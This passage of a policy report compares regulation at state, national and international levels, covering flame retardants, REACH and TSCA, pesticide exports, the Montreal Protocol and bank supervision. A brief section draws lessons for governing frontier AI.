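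The spread was incomplete, however. *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children* reported that house dust in California contained 7 to 10 times as much pentaBDE as dust elsewhere in the United States and Canada. A 2008 study by Ami Zota and colleagues found that blood levels in Californians were nearly twice those of other Americans. These gaps would be hard to explain if everyone had bought the same sofas, so many manufacturers must have sold untreated furniture in other states, perhaps because leaving out an additive is easier than maintaining two formulas for a plastic.

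PBDEs can disrupt hormones and fetal brain development. In 2017, Juleen Lam and colleagues combined several studies and estimated that children's IQ was 3.7 points lower for every tenfold increase in exposure. Those studies were observational, so something else about highly exposed families could explain part of the difference.

TB 117 provided little fire safety to offset this harm. Its test applied a small flame to bare foam, but in a real fire the cover fabric usually burns first and exposes the foam to a much larger flame. The flame retardant industry cited a 1988 government experiment in which treated furnishings gave people far more time to escape, but those furnishings contained much more retardant than TB 117 foam did. Vytenis Babrauskas, the fire scientist who had led the experiment, reviewed the evidence with colleagues in 2011 and concluded that TB 117 offered no significant protection.

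American producers stopped making pentaBDE in 2004, and California banned products containing it in 2006, one or two years before other parts of the country, according to *Polybrominated diphenyl ether serum concentrations in a Californian population of children*. But the flame test remained, so manufacturers switched to other retardants. Chlorinated tris was the most common one in the couches Stapleton's team tested from 2005 onward. In 2011 California put it on the Proposition 65 list as a carcinogen, so for a few years one state rule encouraged companies to use the chemical while another required them to warn about it.

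In 2013 California replaced its open-flame test with a smoldering test that manufacturers can pass without flame retardants. The new test took effect in January 2014, according to *Identifying Chemical Groups for Biomonitoring*, and became compulsory a year later. Congress made it the national furniture standard in December 2020. California had taken almost 40 years to correct the old test. If a federal agency had written that test, the rest of the country would probably have been exposed to flame retardants as heavily as California was.

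### No data, no market

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (registration, evaluation, authorization and restriction of chemicals), took effect in 2007 and requires more than a label. A company that makes or imports at least one metric ton of a substance per year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency before selling it, a principle the law calls "no data, no market." To register, the company must supply data on the substance's properties and hazards, and larger quantities require more data. For chemicals already on the market, the registration deadlines ran until 2018.

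A substance can be registered without a regulator having judged it safe. Stricter controls, called authorization and restriction, apply to far fewer substances. Under authorization, companies may not use certain very hazardous substances after a set date unless the European Commission permits a specific use. The applicant must show that it can control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. A restriction limits or bans particular uses for everyone.

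The choice between these two tools affects whether a rule spreads. A restriction can cover imported goods, so foreign manufacturers that sell to Europe have to comply. Authorization covers the use of a chemical inside the EU but not finished goods from abroad that contain it, so a manufacturer can avoid it by making the product elsewhere and shipping it to Europe.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 put most of the burden of showing that a chemical was risky on the government. According to *Environmental exposures and cancer*, the law treated all chemicals already on the market as safe. *California Out in Front* adds that the law did not require producers to generate toxicity data. The EPA needed evidence of a possible risk before it could demand tests, and to restrict a chemical, it had to choose the least burdensome measure that would work. In 1991 a federal appeals court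 overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban, partly because the agency had not met that requirement. The EPA barely used its power to restrict existing chemicals again until Congress revised the law.

The 2016 revision of TSCA removed the least-burdensome test. It requires the EPA to evaluate the safety of new chemicals, and to set priorities and assess the risks of existing ones, according to *Addressing systemic problems with exposure assessments to protect the public's health*. The EPA has since issued bans on the solvents trichloroethylene and methylene chloride, with some exceptions. TSCA still has no general equivalent of the EU's "no data, no market" rule.

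REACH is also stricter than TSCA, so comparing the two reveals little about how the level of government affects safety. Britain's departure from the EU comes closer to isolating that effect, because in 2021 Great Britain began running its own copy of REACH under a national regulator. The regulator lost access to the full EU registration data, and companies objected to the cost of resubmitting it. The government postponed the deadlines from 2023–2027 to 2026–2030, and in 2025 it proposed a further delay.

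The European Commission has adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and has six more in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). By mid-2025 the British government had decided on one new restriction, for lead ammunition. Britain and the EU began with nearly the same rules, so much of the gap probably comes from Britain running a large system with a smaller staff and less data. The British government may also have been less eager to regulate. The number of restrictions is only a rough guide to safety, because British companies that sell in Europe still have to follow EU rules for those goods.

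### When federal chemicals law overrides the states

The 2016 revision of TSCA also changed what American states may do. Under the old law, preemption rarely mattered because the EPA rarely acted on existing chemicals. Under the new law, preemption applies chemical by chemical. Once the EPA restricts a chemical, or finds that it poses no unreasonable risk, states generally cannot add new restrictions for the uses and risks the agency considered.

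States may also lose the power to act before any federal protection exists. Once the EPA formally defines the scope of its evaluation of a high-priority chemical, states generally cannot adopt new restrictions on the uses within that scope until the agency finishes or misses its deadline. This pause can last about three years. Suppose a state is preparing to ban a solvent in paint strippers when the pause begins. Unless the state obtains a waiver, its residents stay exposed during the pause, and if the EPA then chooses a weaker rule, the state's ban may never take effect. If the EPA bans the solvent nationally, the ban will protect people in every state.

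Congress left several exceptions. States can keep restrictions they adopted before April 22, 2016, and can still act under laws that were in force on August 31, 2003. The second exception protects Proposition 65, including new listings. States can also require companies to report or disclose information. Clean Water Action's *Protect the Toxic Substances Control Act from the Chemical Lobby!*, a campaign page, credits TSCA with upholding the right of states to go further than federal law. States do have that right for chemicals the EPA has not taken up, and they have used it to ban many uses of PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals." The right is much narrower once the EPA has made a decision about a chemical.

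Congress was debating another overhaul of the law in 2026. In August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken it (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*). The same month, the Senate rejected a Democratic measure to stop another delay to a rule requiring companies to report on PFAS (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers (Aidala, 2026, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*). A weaker law looks less likely once the new Congress meets in January, but the Trump administration will still decide how the EPA uses its powers.

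### Other countries copied the law, but did products change?

REACH has had a clear de jure Brussels effect. South Korea passed its own version in 2013, which took effect in 2015. The law has a similar registration system, including joint submissions by companies that sell the same substance. Korea later extended registration to all existing chemicals above one metric ton per year, with deadlines that run until 2030. Turkey adopted a law in 2017 that follows REACH even more closely.

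Korea was also responding to a domestic scandal. In 2011, investigators linked a wave of fatal lung injuries to disinfectants that families had put in their humidifiers. This created strong pressure for tighter rules, and lawmakers could use REACH as a model. Without the European example, Korea would probably still have passed some law, though perhaps a narrower one.

It is harder to find out whether REACH changed products in places that did not copy it. A company can meet the registration duty by submitting data and then sell the same substance as before, in Europe and elsewhere. The European Chemicals Agency publishes much of the data it receives, so regulators abroad can use them without repeating the tests. California's program for safer consumer products, for instance, draws partly on European lists of hazardous chemicals. But data reduce harm only if somebody acts on them, and German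 government scientists found that many early registrations for high-volume chemicals lacked required information.

Restrictions are more likely to change a product, because they set a limit it must meet. Europe's restrictions on several phthalates in toys may have caused some of the American decline in phthalates. But no study like the one by Knox and colleagues seems to have compared chemical levels in people outside Europe before and after an EU restriction under REACH. The case for a de facto Brussels effect in chemicals therefore rests mostly on what companies say and on the economic logic of Bradford's conditions.

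A change in one market doesn't always spread to others. Europe had phased out the flame retardant pentaBDE by 1999, but American furniture makers kept using it for about five more years. Few companies sell the same sofa on both continents, and California's flame test gave American manufacturers a reason to keep using the chemical.

### Banned at home, sold abroad

Pesticides are an even clearer exception. The EU regulates them under a separate law, which can ban farmers from using a pesticide without banning factories from making it for export. Exporters of many such chemicals must notify the importing country, and some exports also need its consent.

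In 2020 the Swiss organization Public Eye and Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative unit, published the EU's export notifications for 2018, when Britain was still a member. Companies had planned to export more than 81,000 metric tons of products containing any of 41 pesticides that European farmers could not use. About a third was paraquat from Britain, a weedkiller that can kill with a single sip and that the EU had banned in 2007. Companies may have shipped less than they planned.

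Bradford's theory predicts this outcome, because the pesticide market is easy to divide by country. Each country approves pesticides separately, and a factory can keep making a product for foreign buyers on the same production line after European farmers stop using it. A paraquat producer would therefore save nothing by leaving its other markets, whereas a shampoo company that reformulates for California can avoid making two versions by selling the new one everywhere.

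These exports count as displaced harm only to the extent that the European ban led producers to sell more abroad, for example at lower prices. If Brazilian farmers would have bought the same amount anyway, the ban left their exposure unchanged and still protected farmworkers in Europe. The EU also limits pesticide residues on imported food, which gives some foreign farmers a reason to stop using a banned product on crops they sell to Europe but does little for workers who grow food for local markets.

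France has banned exports of pesticide products containing banned substances since 2022, but its law left out the pure active ingredients. Companies can also ship the products from another member state, which an EU-wide export ban would prevent. The Commission promised in 2020 to stop companies from producing banned hazardous chemicals for export, but by the end of 2025 it had not proposed a law to do so.

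A broader revision of REACH, which the Commission announced in the same 2020 strategy, has also stalled. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it would have extended registration to certain polymers and made it easier to restrict whole categories of hazardous substances. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a draft in September 2025. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament on April 27, 2026, that the Commission would not issue the proposal. Roswall said that a restriction on PFAS could still come by the end of 2026, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Like other restrictions, it could affect factories outside Europe.

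## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals

A national ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) offers no local protection, unlike an EU pesticide ban, which benefits European farmworkers even if factories keep exporting the pesticide. CFCs, once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, spread through the whole atmosphere, so a ton released in Japan does Brazil as much damage as a ton released in Brazil. High up, they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people and crops from ultraviolet radiation.

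A country that would suffer 1% of the world's harm had reason to act alone only if the benefit to the world was more than 100 times the country's own cost. For the largest countries, acting alone could still be worthwhile. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the treaty's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits to Americans, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries joined. The economist Scott Barrett later used these figures to argue that ozone was an unusually easy problem. Still, by acting alone, the United States would have missed more than 60% of the possible benefit to Americans.

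Some governments restricted CFCs before the Montreal Protocol. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. World production of the two main CFCs fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982. But other uses kept growing, and by 1987 production was back to roughly its 1974 level.

### What the treaty requires

A 1985 convention committed countries to research and monitoring, but not to cuts. Governments adopted binding rules in September 1987 in the Montreal Protocol, which now has 198 members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). At first, the protocol required rich countries only to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. It also froze their use of three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers.

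The limits apply both to what a country produces and to what it consumes, which the original treaty text defines as follows:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The protocol weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone, so a country can choose which CFCs to give up first. A ton of CFC-115, for example, counts as 0.6 tons of CFC-11.

Members can tighten these schedules without renegotiating the treaty. An "adjustment" to the limits on a listed chemical binds every member automatically. Governments used adjustments to turn the 50% cut in CFCs into a full phase-out by 2000, and later moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which takes longer and binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. Ten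 years later, 173 of the 198 members had ratified it.

Developing countries could increase their use of CFCs at first and had until 2010 to stop. The Multilateral Fund, which governments set up in 1990, pays their extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Members regularly argue over the fund's size. In 2026 the treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. Several donor governments objected that the panel had based its estimate on the maximum use the treaty allows instead of actual use, and that earlier funding was still unspent. In November, members settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from previous years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

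The later deadline made it easier for developing countries to join, but it also meant that production could shift to them. After 1996, factories in China and India could still legally make CFCs that American and European companies could not. Smugglers brought some of these CFCs into the United States, often labeled as recycled material, which was still legal to import.

### The cost of staying outside

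Without limits on trade, each country that joined would have made staying out more profitable, because non-members could have supplied the customers that members' factories gave up. The treaty restricted this trade in both directions. Starting in 1990, the amended Article 4 banned members from importing CFCs from non-members. The original version of the article banned developing-country members from exporting CFCs to non-members starting in 1993. Rich members could still export to non-members, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. A rich member that made 100 tons and sold 20 to a non-member was counted as consuming 80 tons before 1993 and 100 tons afterward.

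The treaty also provided for a ban on imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, which threatened countries that exported refrigerators or air-conditioned cars. Non-members that could prove they met the same limits were exempt, so the penalty depended more on a country's conduct than on whether it had joined.

An invented example shows how these rules changed the incentive to join. Suppose a country saves 3 by staying outside and continuing to use CFCs, but would lose trade worth 10 if every other country joined. When members account for 20% of its trade, it loses 2 and stays outside. At 30% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 6 and has good reason to join. Each new member increases the losses of countries still outside, so membership can keep growing once enough large economies have joined.

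The history roughly fits the idea that trade limits drew countries into the protocol. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and cars, joined in 1992 after initially expanding its own CFC production. Taiwan could not join because of its diplomatic status but followed the protocol's limits anyway. But China and India joined only after rich countries had agreed to the fund, so the trade limits were probably not enough on their own. Such limits also don't always work in other treaties. The Basel Convention's trade limits have not stopped the United States, a non-member, from exporting batteries. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* urges negotiators of a plastics treaty to consider a complete import ban against free riders.

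Members can also lose trade rights, though none did for almost four decades. In 2025 the other members suspended North Korea's right to trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an earlier generation of substitutes that do some damage to ozone.

### Less chlorine, and a slow recovery

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The atmosphere responds much more slowly because CFC-11, for example, stays in the air for about 50 years. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole.

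The official scientific assessment of 2022 projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Scientists have published the executive summary of the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page by NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere.

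The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), with a maximum ozone loss about 27% below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, and reports that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. NOAA scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

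Estimates of the harm avoided rely on models of a world without the treaty. The EPA has estimated that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That estimate assumes CFC use would have kept growing without the treaty, so it is too high if countries would have cut CFCs anyway.

### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 was used mainly to make foam. All countries had to stop producing it by 2010, with limited exemptions, and they had reported almost no production since 2006. But in May 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues) estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons, or 25%, since 2012.

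Scientists can estimate emissions from the air alone:

emissions = natural removal + change in the amount in the air

Suppose, in round numbers close to the real ones, that the air holds 5 million tons of CFC-11 and natural processes remove 2% of it, or 100,000 tons, each year. If the total falls by only 30,000 tons in a year, 70,000 tons of new emissions must have entered the air. Concentrations can therefore keep falling while somebody breaks the rules, as happened after 2012.

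The estimate depends on how quickly the atmosphere removes CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues found that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase. The rest looked like new production, because the increase did not match the expected leakage from old foam and refrigerators. Air reaching a station in Hawaii also carried CFC-11 with other industrial pollutants, which suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia.

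Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, an advocacy group, reported that Chinese foam companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019, Matt Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with weather models to trace polluted air back to its source. They found that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 metric tons a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase explained at least 40 to 60% of the global rise.

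China inspected foam companies, shut down illegal producers and tightened its controls. A 2021 follow-up by Montzka's team found that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 average by 2019. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park attributed roughly 60% of the decline to eastern China, with a wide margin of error. The drop probably prevented a substantial delay in ozone recovery, but foam made during the years of illegal production will continue to leak CFC-11.

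The international monitoring network exposed a violation that official reports had missed, but only a national government could enter the factories. The network also took about six years to turn a rise in emissions into a published finding. It could not detect gas still sealed inside new foam or identify which companies had produced it. Much of the world lay outside the range of suitable stations, so the source of the remaining increase is uncertain.

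These gaps remain. Measured levels of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, imply more emissions than countries report. In November 2026, members encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily but failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. WMO has warned that the ability to track long-term ozone recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

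Some emissions also come from legal uses. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% escapes. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that industrial emissions are still slowing the recovery. A treaty that nearly every country has joined can still allow harm if it exempts the activity that causes it.

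### Would countries have stopped anyway?

Skeptics can credit the outcome to national rules, available substitutes and a small number of producers. The treaty's preamble notes that some controls had "already been taken at national and regional levels." About 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that the pattern of early cuts, from 1986 to 1989, was consistent with countries doing what already suited them. Many countries had cut more than the treaty required.

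That is good evidence about the first few years, when the treaty required little. It is much weaker evidence about the full phase-out or about developing countries, whose use of CFCs was growing and which had the most to gain from the fund. The development of substitutes also depended partly on regulation. DuPont scaled back its search for them around 1980, when the threat of further American regulation receded, and expanded it again in 1986 as international controls became likely. A company could expect a worldwide market for replacements under a worldwide rule, but not under a ban in one country.

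The rebound in production before 1987 also suggests that scattered national rules were not enough. But it does not isolate the effect of the level of government, because the early bans covered mainly spray cans, while the treaty eventually covered nearly every use. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 also made governments more willing to act. Rich countries would probably have phased out most CFCs without a treaty, though later. The nearly complete phase-out in developing countries is much harder to explain without the trade limits and the fund.

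### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI shares one of these favorable conditions, since only a handful of companies build the leading models. That may not last, because the cost of training a model to a given level of ability tends to fall over time. In the CFC-11 episode, small, hidden plants were able to make a chemical that large companies had abandoned.

Governments also disagree much more about the harm from AI than they did about ozone. The ozone science was still unsettled in 1987, and governments adopted the treaty about two weeks before researchers announced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs caused the ozone hole. But scientists already had a specific chemical mechanism to test, and governments could begin with a 50% cut and tighten it as the evidence improved. No comparable measurement would settle how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe.

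AI also differs from ozone-depleting chemicals in how easily the harmful part can be replaced. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, and DuPont could earn money selling the replacement. Some safeguards let an AI developer sell nearly the same product. But if the dangerous ability is also the valuable one, no replacement offers the benefit without the risk, and limiting that ability would cost the developer far more than switching coolants cost a refrigerator maker.

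Unlike ozone-depleting chemicals, AI development leaves no trace in the air that other countries can sample. Outsiders can spot large data centers in satellite images and estimate their power use, but they can't tell from this which model is running inside or whether the developer tested it. Verifying an AI agreement would require access to chips, records or facilities, and a government can refuse that access more easily than it can stop its neighbors from sampling the air.

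An AI treaty might also have less room for violations than the Montreal Protocol. The extra CFC-11 emitted after 2012 was about 4% of the gas's peak emissions in the late 1980s, so the rest of the world's cuts kept most of their benefit. But if one country let a dangerous model's weights leak, that could undo most of the benefit of other countries' precautions.

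## The same banking rules under state, federal and European supervisors

Bank examiners routinely work inside the firms they supervise, whereas only the Chinese government could enter the foam factories that broke the Montreal Protocol. Examiners also leave detailed records, which show what changes when a bank moves from a state to a federal examiner, or from a national to a European authority, under the same rules.

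### Two examiners taking turns

Every American bank holds a charter, or license, from either a state or the federal government. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it doesn't.

Each examination ends in a rating called CAMELS, after the six things examiners assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A poor rating raises a bank's deposit insurance premium and can block a merger or a new branch.

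Simply comparing state ratings with federal ones would mislead, because banks choose their charters, and a weak bank might pick the supervisor it expects to be lenient. A 1994 law let state and federal examiners take turns examining healthy banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, to spare them two examinations in the same year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to avoid the selection problem, comparing state and federal ratings of the same bank for 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. A bank's health can change between examinations, but the calendar determines who comes next, so federal examiners should be no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank is doing worse.

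Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did, which is about a third of the typical variation in a single bank's ratings over time. The gap was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Of 5,946 downgrades, federal examiners made 62% and state examiners 38%. Agarwal and colleagues describe federal downgrades as almost twice as frequent, but the ratio is about 1.6 overall and 2.7 among banks that the Federal Reserve examined. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so ratings tended to worsen after a federal examination and partly recover after a state one.

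After a federal examination, banks also reported a higher share of nonperforming loans (roughly, those at least 90 days overdue), by 0.04 percentage points on an average of 1.16%. Their main capital ratio was 0.07 points higher, on an average of 16.1%, and their return on assets was 0.02 points lower, on an average of 0.96%. These effects are small, perhaps because each supervisor had only a year or so before the other took over. Banks probably reported more bad loans because federal examiners made them admit to losses sooner, which also lowered their profits, and not because they lent more recklessly. Lending grew at about the same pace under both supervisors.

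The start of the rotation provides a second test. Before then, federal examiners examined these banks every year, alongside state examiners. Once the two began to alternate, ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to similar federally chartered institutions, and reported bad loans fell by 0.15 percentage points. This suggests that a strict supervisor loses some of its influence when it shares the job with a lenient one.

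### Why the states were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues tested several explanations, and concern for the local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings widened by about half. This resembles the spillover problem in pollution. If a state closes a bank, the state's own residents lose jobs and credit, but if it waits and the bank fails at greater cost, a national insurance fund pays most of that cost. The states were therefore most lenient during downturns, when banks most needed attention.

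Examiners' skill also mattered. States whose examiners had more experience gave banks ratings closer to those of the federal agencies, and there is weaker evidence that spending on training had the same effect. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the department's budget made no detectable difference.

Examiners might also go easy on banks that could later hire them, a problem often called the revolving door. Agarwal and colleagues used online résumés to estimate how many state examiners moved on to jobs in finance. States where more examiners did so were stricter. This could be because banks hire the best examiners, so the finding doesn't rule out the revolving door, but it doesn't support it as an explanation for the states' leniency either.

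State banking departments, unlike the two federal agencies, charge the banks they examine, and larger banks pay more. These fees might explain why state examiners were more lenient toward larger banks, but those banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, which might explain it too. Rehm reports in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* that Amit Seru, one of the four economists, conceded that they had no conclusive evidence that fees were to blame.

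### The state supervisors reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents the state agencies, objected in a published letter on an early draft of the study that state and federal examiners work together no matter who leads an examination (CSBS, 2012). It said they share their findings and often meet a bank's managers together, especially when they expect a downgrade. This is probably true, but cooperation should narrow the gap between their ratings rather than cause it. CSBS also noted that supervisors can change a rating between examinations and often did so during the financial crisis.

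Bill Haraf, then California's banking commissioner, told Rehm that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between visits. Seru answered that over 15 years, such changes should not consistently go in the same direction. His answer is convincing because the fixed schedule prevents federal examiners from timing their visits to a bank's bad months. Haraf also suspected bias because two of the four economists worked in the Federal Reserve System. Seru said the Federal Reserve had not influenced the paper, but outsiders cannot easily check the analysis because the ratings are confidential.

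CSBS had a stronger objection to the draft's main example, Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history. Both of the bank's supervisors were federal. CSBS added that federal agencies never took formal enforcement action against the largest banks that taxpayers rescued. Citigroup's liquidity rating was still a 3 in November 2008, when federal officials were deciding whether to rescue it. The rotation covers only state-chartered banks, most of them small, so the finding that federal examiners are stricter may not hold for the largest banks.

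The early draft also suggested that banks had captured their state supervisors. CSBS called this insulting and unsupported, and the 2013 version reports no evidence of corruption.

The hardest objection to answer is that the rotation can show which supervisor was stricter, but not which was right. To judge that, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks. States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures, and the FDIC sold the assets of troubled banks there at steeper discounts. However, a deep local recession could explain both patterns, since it makes banks fail and also makes state examiners more lenient.

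The study also followed individual banks and found that a bank was about 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" (one rated 4 or 5) when the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider. This estimate controls for the bank's earlier ratings and for disagreement between examiners in either direction. Leniency probably delayed corrective action at some banks, but the study cannot show how many failures it caused, because the outcome it measures is another supervisor's rating rather than bank failure.

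### The European Central Bank takes over

In November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of about 130 of the euro area's largest banks, mostly those with more than €30 billion in assets. National authorities kept supervising smaller banks under the same capital rules. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) studied 43 German banks, of which 29 moved to the ECB and 14 stayed with the German authorities.

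A bank's capital is the money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The amount it needs for a loan depends on the loan's risk weight:

required capital = loan × risk weight × required capital ratio

If the required ratio is 10%, a €100 million loan with a risk weight of 47% needs €4.7 million of capital. The banks in the study calculated risk weights with their own models, which supervisors had to approve. A lenient supervisor could therefore let a bank hold less capital without changing any rule.

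Many German firms borrow from several banks, and Haselmann and colleagues used this to separate the supervisor's effect from changes in the firms. They compared the risk weights that two banks gave the same firm in the same quarter, when one bank was moving to ECB supervision and the other was staying under local supervision. If the firm's prospects worsened, both banks should have raised its risk weight. After the ECB took over, risk weights at the banks it supervised rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to the others. For a typical €100 million loan, this would raise the required capital from €4.7 million to about €5.4 million. Loss rates on the loans did not change, so the ECB was requiring more capital for the same risk.

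The ECB took over supervision of the largest banks, so the effect might have come from their size rather than their new supervisor. To check, Haselmann and colleagues compared banks of similar size and complexity. The ECB's supervisory teams include staff from other euro-area countries where a bank has subsidiaries, so the share of foreign supervisors varied across German banks. Risk weights rose by about 2 points more at banks where that share was larger.

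The ECB also ended a privilege that larger banks had under the German authorities. For loans to the same firm, the larger banks had assigned risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did, although their loss rates were 0.6 points higher. The gap in risk weights disappeared once the ECB took over supervision.

Haselmann and colleagues attribute the old favoritism to self-interest, since large banks can lobby harder and offer supervisors more attractive jobs. They argue that if the authorities had been protecting the local economy, banks with heavy losses would also have received favorable treatment, but they did not. This differs from the American explanation, but the two are hard to separate because a large bank's troubles also do more damage to the local economy. Both studies found that local supervisors were gentler with larger firms. A similar bias toward the leading developers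 would matter a great deal in frontier AI.

### Less local knowledge, and a new place for risk

CSBS had argued that state examiners understand local conditions that federal agencies miss. The German data offer some support for this. Haselmann and colleagues scored how well banks' risk models ranked borrowers who later defaulted as riskier than those who repaid, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.634 to 0.614 at the larger banks under the ECB and rose from 0.518 to 0.585 at locally supervised banks.

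The decline at the ECB's banks is small, and their models were still slightly better than those of locally supervised banks. But the locally supervised banks improved over the same years. The ECB's banks also produced estimates of default risk that varied less from borrower to borrower than before. The ECB seems to have pushed banks toward caution without helping them tell good borrowers from bad ones.

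Higher risk weights made lending more expensive for the ECB's banks, especially to risky firms. These banks cut lending to the same firm by about 10% relative to locally supervised banks, and by more if the firm had a high risk of default. They also shed many of their riskier corporate bonds, and smaller banks came to hold most of them. Risk therefore moved within a single country, from banks with a strict supervisor to banks with a lenient one. Total lending in Germany did not fall, but firms that had relied on the ECB's banks ended up with about 2.5% fewer employees than firms that had borrowed elsewhere.

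Haselmann and colleagues consider the shift's net effect on stability unclear. It might help, because the authorities can close a small bank more easily than a large one, but it might also hurt, because smaller banks have less sophisticated risk management and a more lenient supervisor.

### How national authorities softened a European rule

Three years before the ECB took over, national authorities had shown how much they could weaken a rule they were supposed to enforce. In October 2011, the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, told 61 large banks to raise their core capital ratio from at least 5% to 9% by the following June. Each bank's national supervisor had to approve its plan for getting there. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, examined how 48 of these banks reached the target. The ratio is roughly:

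capital ratio = (book equity − deductions) / risk-weighted assets

Book equity is the owners' stake in a bank, as recorded in its accounts. The deductions remove items that may be worthless in a crisis, such as goodwill (the amount a bank paid for a company above the value of that company's assets). A bank can therefore raise its ratio by adding equity, reducing its risk-weighted assets or shrinking the deductions, but only the first two necessarily improve its balance sheet.

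Between 2010 and 2012, the average bank's capital ratio rose by 2.02 percentage points. Smaller deductions from capital accounted for 0.80 points, more than either new equity (0.61) or lower risk-weighted assets (0.60). When Gropp and colleagues recalculated the ratios without the deductions and compared the banks under the new requirement with 143 European banks outside the exercise, they found no significant gain. The price of insuring these banks' debt against default did not fall relative to the price for other banks either, which suggests that investors did not think they had become safer. At the weakest banks, an accounting measure of stability worsened.

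The deductions shrank most in Portugal and Italy, where governments had helped the banks. In December 2011, about six weeks after the announcement, Italy let banks convert certain tax assets that reduced their regulatory capital into government-backed tax credits. Both countries also underwrote hybrid securities, which counted toward the 9% target but were not part of a bank's book equity.

Deductions fell more in countries whose supervisors had more discretion and in those where credit was likely to become scarcer. Gropp and colleagues found no evidence that national champions had captured their supervisors or that upcoming elections mattered. As in the American study, concern for the local economy fits the results best, though a comparison of only 18 countries cannot establish the cause. *Supranational rules, national discretion?* (Mosk, 2021), a summary of the research, recommends simple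 rules because they leave national authorities less room than complex ones to help their own banks. The ECB's takeover of supervision solved only part of the problem, because governments still write their own tax and bankruptcy laws.

### Did stricter supervision make banks safer?

More capital should make a bank safer, but higher requirements can also push risk elsewhere. Alves, Marques and Silva (2022), in *Transnational banking supervision, distance-to-distress and credit risk*, compared 81 banks under the ECB with 67 large banks in European countries outside the euro area. They used a common measure of how far a bank is from insolvency:

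distance to distress = (equity / assets + return on assets) / volatility of returns

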